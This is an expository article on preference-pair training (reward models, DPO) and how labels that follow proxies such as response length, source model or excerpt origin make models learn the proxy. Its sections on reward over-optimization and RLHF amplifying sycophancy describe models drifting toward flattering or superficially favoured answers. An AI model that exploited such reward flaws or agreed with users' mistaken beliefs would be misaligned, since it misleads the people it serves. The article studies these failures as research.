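# Preference labels that track a convenient proxy instead of the intended criterion

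## Preference pairs, labelling rules and proxies

A language model's first round of training teaches it to continue text, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Developers add later rounds to close that gap, and one of the most widely used methods trains on *preference pairs*. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. The labels are meant to record which response is better, but checking that is slow and expensive, and in many datasets the labels follow something easier to compute, such as which model wrote a response or how long it is.

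The usual reason for working with comparisons, which Lambert gives in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. The method became standard with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Developers still train on such pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 of them built for one model.

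### Fitting a reward model

A *reward model* gives each response a score. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to $x$. The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

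Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. A pair costs 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two.

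The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and a score has no absolute meaning, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. In another of Zhao's examples, a rater prefers a more cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits an important caveat. This label alone doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution or length. The reward model has to infer that from many other pairs.

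### Optimizing the policy, with or without a reward model

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*. Once they have a reward model $r_\phi$, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. For InstructGPT, OpenAI optimized this objective with reinforcement learning. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the policy based on the score.

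Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

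$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The ratio of the two factors is then 4, and its logarithm is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the Index SLM team's value, the policy now implies a probability of 0.53 that the chosen response wins. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), that probability is 0.67. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks differently from the labels.

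Both losses take a prompt, two texts, and a label showing which text was chosen. Neither takes the reason for the choice as input.

### Labelling rule, intended criterion, proxy

The *labelling rule* is the procedure that decides which response to mark "chosen". It can be a person with written instructions, a language model acting as judge, or a line of code, and it includes any later processing. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug at this stage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that the corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples.

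The *intended criterion* is the property the label is supposed to record, such as correctness or support from a document. Developers do not always ask labellers to judge it. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were the properties the team really cared about.

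A *proxy* is an easily computed feature that the label follows in place of the intended criterion. It can be visible in the text, like length, or a fact about how the response was produced, like the name of the model that wrote it. Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the criterion. Shortness is at best a proxy for helpfulness, but it is the criterion when the prompt asks for a one-sentence answer. Useful proxies agree with the criterion most of the time. A *conflict pair* is a pair of responses where the proxy favours one and the intended criterion favours the other.

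To train a model that answers questions about long documents, a hypothetical developer collects 1,000 questions. For each question, the same model writes two answers, one from a short relevant excerpt and one from the whole document. The labelling rule always marks the answer from the excerpt as chosen, on the theory that models read short texts more reliably than long ones. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs built this way. The intended criterion is whether the document as a whole supports the answer, and the proxy is whether the answer was written from the excerpt.

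The answer from the excerpt is the better-supported one in 800 of the 1,000 pairs and the worse one in the other 200, which are the conflict pairs. For instance, an excerpt from a contract may give a notice period of 30 days, while an appendix outside the excerpt extends it to 60. Nobody identifies the conflict pairs, because the rule assigns its marks without anyone reading either answer.

### How a label comes to follow a proxy

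In the document example, a fixed rule puts the proxy directly into the labels. If someone swapped the two texts, the mark would stay with the excerpt slot. Fixed rules like this are now used on a large scale. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for OLMo 3, an open language model. The data include 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response always comes from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected response from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family.

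A fixed labelling rule does not have to rely on a proxy. Lambert describes preference pairs for teaching a model to obey constraints such as "respond in all lowercase". The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, then labels the response that obeys it as preferred. A few lines of code can check whether a text is in lowercase, so the label records the intended criterion. Without that check, the label would only record which prompt the model had received.

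Proxies also enter when annotators read both responses but favour some feature of them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes, in summarising earlier work, that raters also favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and responses that match the user's own views. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government site where visitors vote between two model responses. It warns that some voters may not read both carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, and that response speed may also sway them.

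An annotator's bias can vary in strength, and it is harder to see than a fixed rule because a biased annotator will sometimes still pick the better response in a conflict pair. *BA-DPO* (2026) built a dataset in which the bias was known exactly. It took 7,177 pairs from a public corpus, signed responses with gender-coded or race-coded names, and had simulated annotators with planted biases relabel all the pairs. When both responses had the same name or no name, quality alone decided the label. When two different responses had names from different groups, both quality and bias affected the label, and the pair was a conflict pair if the favoured name was on the worse response.

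Labels can track a proxy even when every label is correct, if developers sample or filter the chosen and rejected responses differently. For its judge models, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) kept the chosen responses from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write additional rejected responses with deliberate flaws. GPT-4o then confirmed that the original chosen response was still better. The added pairs may include no conflict pairs, but GPT-4o wrote the rejected response in every one. Any phrasing habit peculiar to GPT-4o therefore becomes a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data even though the intended criterion does not depend on it.

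The Index SLM team faced the same choice with its safety data. One scheme paired a human-written refusal, as chosen, with the model's own response, as rejected, which would have made human authorship coincide with the label. The team adopted the other scheme, in which the model wrote both. Filters can also introduce this kind of difference. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped every pair in which the chosen or rejected sequence exceeded 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A limit on the rejected sequence alone would have tied length to the label.

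### Noise, disagreement and over-optimization

A wrong label does not by itself point to a proxy. Imagine a labeller who checks each of the 1,000 document answers for support but slips at random on one pair in five. On average this labeller gets 800 pairs right, exactly as many as the excerpt rule. The two sets of labels still look quite different:

| How the 1,000 pairs get their labels | Chosen answer is the better-supported one | Chosen answer comes from the excerpt |
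|---|---|---|
| Faultless check of support | 1,000 | 800 |
| Check of support with 20% random slips | 800 on average | 680 on average |
| Excerpt rule | 800 | 1,000 |

Random slips weaken every pattern in the labels, including their link with the excerpt, whereas the excerpt rule makes that link perfect. Repeating the labelling can also reduce random slips, because several careless checkers can correct one another by majority vote, but the excerpt rule gives the same 200 wrong marks every time.

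The error rate in a set of preference labels is a poor guide to how the errors will affect a reward model unless one also knows which pairs are mislabelled. Wu trained small reward models on a public dataset after swapping 30 per cent of its labels. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the largest gap in score reversed 23 per cent of one model's preferences. Swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gap reversed 40 per cent, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random.

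The labellers of the InstructGPT data agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and the remaining disagreements were not necessarily due to carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to vague tasks or differences in taste over style. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so each may be applying a criterion faithfully. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues distinguish this from judgements that shift with surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn.

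A proxy can be hard to distinguish from the intended criterion. If some users want long answers, length is part of the criterion for them, and only a stated criterion can settle whether it is a proxy. Annotators who all favour the longer response will also agree with one another, so high agreement doesn't show that their labels track the criterion. Labels from individual annotators would help to sort this out, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference corpora keep them. The paper uses a corpus of 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts.

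Even faultless labels do not guarantee a good policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of a human and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs by always preferring the response with the higher score, trained smaller reward models on these pairs, and optimized policies against them. True quality rose at first and then fell. This is called *over-optimization*. The learned reward is only an estimate, and enough optimization leads the policy to responses that the estimate overrates. Papers on the subject often call the reward model itself the "proxy". When the labels themselves track a proxy, the fault occurs one step earlier, because the reward model is trained to estimate the wrong criterion.

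Over-optimization also differs in that collecting more comparisons can reduce it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the distance the policy may move from its starting point. More comparisons support more optimization, even when the labels are randomly noisy. But the law assumes that the labels depend on true quality. If the developer in the document example collected 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the excerpt rule would produce 20,000 conflict pairs, all labelled in favour of the worse-supported answer.

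## Why training follows the proxy instead of the criterion

In the document example, the excerpt rule and a labeller who makes random mistakes both mark the better-supported answer as chosen in 80 per cent of pairs, but the two sets of labels produce very different rewards. A calculation with two features shows why.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Put the two answers to each question in random order. Let $c=+1$ if the document better supports the first answer and $c=-1$ if it better supports the second. Let $p=+1$ if the first answer came from the excerpt and $p=-1$ if the second did. The two features agree in 80 per cent of pairs. Suppose the reward model can compute both features and nothing else, so that the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

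$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(w_c\,c + w_p\,p)$$

Training then only has to find the weight $w_c$ on the criterion and the weight $w_p$ on the proxy.

With the noisy labels, when the first answer is the better-supported one, the labeller picks it with probability 0.8, wherever it came from. A perfect fit therefore needs both $\sigma(w_c+w_p)=0.8$ and $\sigma(w_c-w_p)=0.8$. These equations give $w_p=0$ and $w_c=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so all the weight goes to the criterion.

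With the excerpt labels, the chosen answer leads by $w_p+w_c$ in the 80 per cent of pairs where the features agree and by $w_p-w_c$ in the conflict pairs. The average loss is

$$0.8\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(w_p+w_c)}\big)+0.2\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(w_p-w_c)}\big)$$

Raising $w_p$ lowers both terms, so no finite value is best. It grows until training ends or regularization (a penalty on large weights) stops it. Raising $w_c$ lowers one term but raises the other. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_c^2+w_p^2)$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the best weights are 3.19 on the proxy and 0.54 on the criterion. With $\lambda=0.0001$, they are 7.04 and 0.61. As the penalty weakens, $w_p$ keeps growing but $w_c$ stays below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so the proxy's share of the weight approaches 100 per cent. The weight on the criterion never changes a ranking, because the proxy always outweighs it.

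| | Noisy labels | Excerpt labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with the criterion | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs in which the learned reward favours the better-supported answer | 100% | 80% |
| The same, among conflict pairs only | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement of the learned reward with new labels made the same way | 80% | 100% |

An agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish noise from a proxy. The usual check, accuracy on held-out pairs, is misleading here because it gives a higher score to the reward that is wrong on every conflict pair. That reward's 80 per cent also depends on how common conflict pairs are. If they made up 60 per cent of cases in use, it would favour the better-supported answer only 40 per cent of the time.

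### Core and spurious features

Real responses have many features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of them and to DPO. It studies a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features and $\theta$ holds their weights. If $\Delta\phi$ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training, the DPO loss reduces to $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)]$. This is the same kind of logistic fit as in the document example.

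*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides features into *core* features (which it calls "causal"), which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which do not. The paper explains the division by supposing that someone repeats the whole data collection with a different labeller or a different model writing the answers. The link between core features and quality would stay the same, but the correlations between spurious features and quality might change.

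The margin by which the policy favours the chosen response splits in the same way:

$$\beta\,\tilde\theta_c^\top\Delta\phi_c+\beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s$$

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's reliance on spurious features by the mean square of $\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s$. This measure is zero only if spurious features never change the margin.

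The main theorem of Moya and colleagues concerns the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. It rests on three assumptions:

- Changing only the spurious features of a response leaves people's preferences as they were.
- Margins stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic function.
- No feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

The solution then depends only on the mean differences $\mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ and the average products $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$. With one core and one spurious feature it gives

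$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The theorem states that if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the terms cancel exactly.

Training can lead a model to rely on a spurious feature in two ways. The first is through a mean difference, when chosen responses have more of the feature on average. This acts from the first update, when each weight moves in proportion to its feature's mean difference. The second is through a correlation between the spurious feature and core features, which the paper calls leakage. Leakage can act even when the mean difference is zero. Suppose chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, but the chosen one is longer where it is much better and shorter where it is only slightly better.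 The formula gives length a negative weight, because subtracting length makes the margins more even.

For the excerpt labels, the mean differences are $\mu_c=0.6$ and $\mu_s=1$, and $\Sigma_{cs}=0.6$. The formula gives the proxy a weight of $2/\beta$ and the criterion a weight of exactly zero. For the noisy labels, $\mu_s$ is 0.36, so the numerator of the proxy's weight is $0.36-0.6\times0.6=0$, and the proxy gets no weight.

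This cancellation is less of a coincidence than the word "generically" suggests. It happens whenever the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula in the core features alone and the learner has those features, because a fit with unlimited data then recovers the true weights, including zeros for every spurious feature. The theorem is therefore better read as explaining how reliance on spurious features can arise than as proving that every preference dataset produces it. The cancellation also takes more than one update. The first update on the noisy labels moves the two weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.36, and only later updates remove the proxy's weight, so a short training run can leave some of it in place.

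The excerpt rule breaks the paper's first assumption, since swapping the sources of the two answers would swap the label. The formula still applies, because it uses only averages of the data, but its meaning changes. The policy has correctly learned a labelling rule that is wrong. A commenter raised this case under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper. The commenter argued that if labels follow how good an answer looks at a glance, and this has a correlation of 0.8 with how good it is, then the look of the answer predicts the labels best and training puts nearly all the weight on it, and the authors agreed.

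### Why more data from the same source does not help

The quantities $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs makes their estimates more precise but does not change their true values. Moya and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best policy for the conditions of use is at most an estimation term plus a shift term. The estimation term shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ pairs, while the shift term does not depend on $n$. To first order, the shift term depends on the spurious weight multiplied by the change in $\mu_s$ between training and use, so by this measure relying on the spurious feature does no harm as long as its relation to the labels stays the same.

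Their experiment with a small neural network fits this account. Each item had a hidden quality, ten noisy core features, ten spurious features and a shortcut feature that tracked quality with much less noise. A fixed random network scrambled all of these, so the trained network never received them separately. On a test that reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was about 25 per cent whether the network was trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. Using the shortcut made sense given the training data, where it was the clearest sign of quality.

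The paper's language-model experiment used descriptions of pairs of hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, and every label in the ordinary training pairs was correct. Irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. After DPO training on 5,000 such pairs, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, chose the better hotel in 92 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, in 74 per cent when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and in 64 per cent when they were correlated with lower quality. Tie training, the paper's proposed remedy, raised the last figure to 87 per cent.

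The hotel result shows that a language model can learn to rely on a proxy even when every label is correct. It is weaker evidence about the effect of more data, because the flat curve from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs comes from the small network. Both datasets are also synthetic, with stronger correlations than most found in real data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar plateau in robotics. Its two baseline methods improved little as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing their reliance on spurious features.

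Data from a different source can help if they change the balance of labels in conflict pairs. In the two-feature model, the reward ranks conflict pairs by support once more than half of their labels do. In the document example, that means correcting the labels on more than 100 of the 200 conflict pairs.

### What preference pairs cannot identify

A more flexible reward model does not solve the problem either, because some of the necessary information is not in the pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a response as a bundle of underlying features and requires that every combination of feature values have some chance of appearing in the data, a condition called latent positivity. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. If the document example had contained no conflict pairs, the labels would have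 constrained only the sum $w_c+w_p$, and a reward based on support would have fitted exactly as well as one based on the excerpt. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the effects can be separated in principle, but this takes much more data. One of the paper's examples is completeness and brevity, since few answers have both.

The excerpt labels meet this condition because support and source disagree in 200 conflict pairs. Those pairs show what determined the labels, but not what the developer wanted the labels to record.

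Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, puts this second gap in mathematical form. Suppose the log-odds that a labeller picks response $i$ over response $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+a_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j)$$

where $R$ is the value the labeller would assign after careful thought, $a_{ij}$ is the attention paid to the comparison, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Now choose any values $v_i$ whatsoever in place of $R_i$. Setting $\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-a_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$ reproduces the observed choices exactly. Without some outside restriction on attention and defaults, the comparisons are compatible with every possible ranking of the responses.

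A good fit to the labels doesn't show that a model has learned the intended criterion. Suppose all labellers give the same attention $a$ to response $i$'s quality on that criterion, $R_i$, and share a taste for certain formats, which adds $b_i$ to its score. Their choices then fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with scores $aR_i+b_i$. If response A is better by one point of $aR$ but response B's format is worth 1.5 points more, B scores half a point higher overall and labellers choose it 62 per cent of the time.

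Uneven attention can be detected from the labels alone. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and attention that varies from pair to pair generally breaks this rule. Xing found violations larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. A consistent preference for one format satisfies the rule, and so does always favouring one source. Detecting these biases takes information from outside the labels, such as a separate check of the conflict pairs against the criterion.

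### When the proxy does not take over

The argument so far has three premises, each of which can be false: the proxy can be detected in the text, it predicts the label, and the learner finds it.

A proxy is legible if the learner can work it out from the prompt and the two responses. Bold headings are fully legible. Answers don't state whether they came from an excerpt, but the two-feature calculation gave the reward model this fact as an input. In practice, answers may contain only a trace of their source, for instance if those from the whole document mention more sections. Suppose the trace points to the right source in a fraction $q$ of pairs, and its errors are independent of which answer is better supported. The fit then gives the trace a weight of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, while the criterion, which matches 80 per cent of the excerpt labels, gets $\ln 4$.

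| How often the trace identifies the excerpt answer | Weight on support | Weight on the trace | Conflict pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 50% (no trace) | 1.39 | 0 | 100% |

If the text contains no trace of the proxy, errors in the excerpt labels act like random noise, and the reward model learns the criterion. It learns the proxy only when the text reveals the proxy more reliably than the criterion matches the labels. A crude labelling rule can therefore still work, provided the mislabelled pairs have no other visible feature in common. If the rule tends to fail on contracts with long appendices, for example, the reward model can learn that pattern instead.

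With the noisy labels, the proxy (an answer's source) does not help predict the label once the learner knows which answer is better supported. But the learner may not be able to judge support accurately. Suppose every label is correct, the proxy agrees with the criterion in 80 per cent of pairs, and the learner judges support correctly in only 70 per cent, with independent errors. The best fit then gives the proxy a weight of 1.39 and the learner's own judgement a weight of 0.85. Because the proxy has the larger weight, the reward is wrong on every pair where the proxy and the criterion conflict, even though every label is correct. Correct labels protect against a proxy only to the extent that the learner can judge the criterion. This matters most for criteria such as factual accuracy, which are hard to judge from the text alone.

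A learner may also fail to find a proxy that is legible and predictive, but early stopping and regularization do not reliably keep it from finding one. On the excerpt labels, the first update already moves the proxy's weight further than the criterion's, in the ratio 1 to 0.6. A penalty ten times stronger than $\lambda=0.01$ shrinks the weights to 1.50 and 0.46, but the proxy's remains larger. A small model trained on 1,000 pairs may miss a subtler proxy, such as a faint habit of phrasing, and the labels then act on it like noise. A larger model might pick up the same habit, so a clean result with the small model would not rule out the proxy.

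### Why optimization enlarges a small reliance

A reward that leans only slightly on a proxy can still change a policy a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but their result covers any attribute of a response. The policy that maximizes reward under the divergence penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. If $g(y)$ measures the attribute, its average changes by

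$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g(y),\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

with both quantities computed under the reference policy. The attribute becomes more common exactly when it goes along with higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Under weak optimization, this reduces for a yes-or-no attribute to whether responses that have it score higher on average than responses that don't.

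Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, and the reward gives lists an extra 0.2 points and otherwise scores both groups alike. In a direct comparison, an answer with a list would be preferred only 55 per cent of the time. But with $\beta=0.1$, optimization multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the share of answers with lists rises from 20 to 65 per cent. With $\beta=0.05$, it rises to 93 per cent. DPO behaves the same way, because with a smaller $\beta$ the policy has to change more to fit the same preferences.

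The same process also strengthens whatever the reward gets right, so the proxy needs some advantage to be strengthened more. Often its advantage is that it is easy to vary. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in a yes-or-no attribute is proportional to $\pi_1(1-\pi_1)$, where $\pi_1$ is the share of reference responses that have it. A model can add a list to almost any answer, but it may solve a hard problem only once in a hundred attempts. A bonus of 0.2 points for correct solutions would raise the success rate from 1 to 7 per cent, while the same bonus for lists would raise the share of answers containing them from 20 to 65 per cent.

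Selection without further training has a similar effect. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the proxy outweighs everything else in the reward and appears in 20 per cent of responses, it appears in 59 per cent of the selected ones with $N=4$ and in 97 per cent with $N=16$.

Increasing optimization pressure can reverse the direction in which a model's behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which a few rare responses with very high rewards cause this reversal. But in their sycophancy experiments, a reward gap led to a change in behaviour in every configuration they tried.

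Optimization can also make the policy worse by the intended criterion. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and constructs a case in which training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. Suppose bulleted lists went with better answers in the training pairs, but for the questions users now ask, only 30 per cent of answers with lists are good, against 60 per cent of those without. Before optimization, 20 per cent of answers have lists, and 54 per cent of all answers are good. Once optimization raises the share with lists to 65 per cent, only about 41 per cent of all answers are good.

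## Labels assigned by which model wrote the response

One of the cheapest ways to label preference pairs is to have two models of different strength answer each prompt and always mark the stronger model's response as chosen. This method uses authorship as a proxy for quality, the intended criterion, and nobody reads either response. The labels cost nothing once the responses exist, whereas Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the price of GPT-4o's ratings for one open model's preference data at about $10,000.

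### Early datasets and what a re-rating found

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on preference labels based partly on model size. They had LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answer the same prompts, and ranked the answers on the assumption that larger models with more and better examples in their prompts answer better. They warned that such assumptions "are often wrong" and found that the wrong labels made training unstable. They removed likely generation failures and kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, agreed with the label. This left about 13,000 pairs.

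Other developers took the chosen responses from a commercial model and the rejected ones from a small open model. In Intel's dataset orca_dpo_pairs, these models were GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B respectively, according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, GPT-4 Turbo rated both responses in all 12,859 pairs. It rated the rejected response higher in about 2,000 pairs and the two equal in about 4,000. The original labels therefore matched its ratings in just over half of all pairs, or about 77 per cent of pairs excluding ties. Because GPT-4 Turbo belongs to the same family as GPT-4, its ratings may have been biased towards the chosen responses.

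Argilla then swapped the labels that the judge disagreed with and dropped the ties, the pairs with a low-rated chosen response, and the pairs with prompts from a common maths benchmark. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than one trained on the whole original dataset. Because Argilla made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the wrong labels had hurt performance.

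A person can also replace the stronger model, as in the refusal scheme that the Index SLM team decided not to use. Recent datasets more often compare responses from two sizes of the same model. The OLMo 3 pairs described earlier do this, and Geng and colleagues had already studied the approach in detail.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues asked whether a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than what it already writes. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that for some natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, imitating the chosen response $y_w$ does not help a model, but preference training on $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ makes the model's responses better than $y_w$. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

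In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback after removing every response by a model near or above the level of the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, the 8B model was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and its average rose to 64.3. Training it on the reversed labels instead lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain depended on which response was labeled as preferred.

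Geng and colleagues started their main experiment from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. In that recipe, several strong models answer each prompt and GPT-4o scores the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. The dataset had 264,806 response pairs. They also tried two other pairs of small models, and had GPT-4o relabel the responses from the best model pair.

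| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model. The result also held for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 when trained on the size-labelled pairs and 54.8 when trained on its original preference data.

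GPT-4o agreed with the size labels on 80.5 per cent of pairs. Reversing the labels on the other fifth raised some benchmark scores and lowered others, but did not raise the average. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, rose from 57.7 to 62.4, while the score on MATH fell from 42.6 to 40.6. The experiment shows that training can tolerate a good deal of disagreement with a judge. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so its agreement rate doesn't establish that 80.5 per cent of the labels were correct. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65 per cent of the time.

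To see how large the difference in quality has to be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the gap between the two models' average ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The 72B model was better on average, so the labels favoured the better responses on average. But the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the student's own, lowering their probabilities teaches the student to avoid good behaviour.

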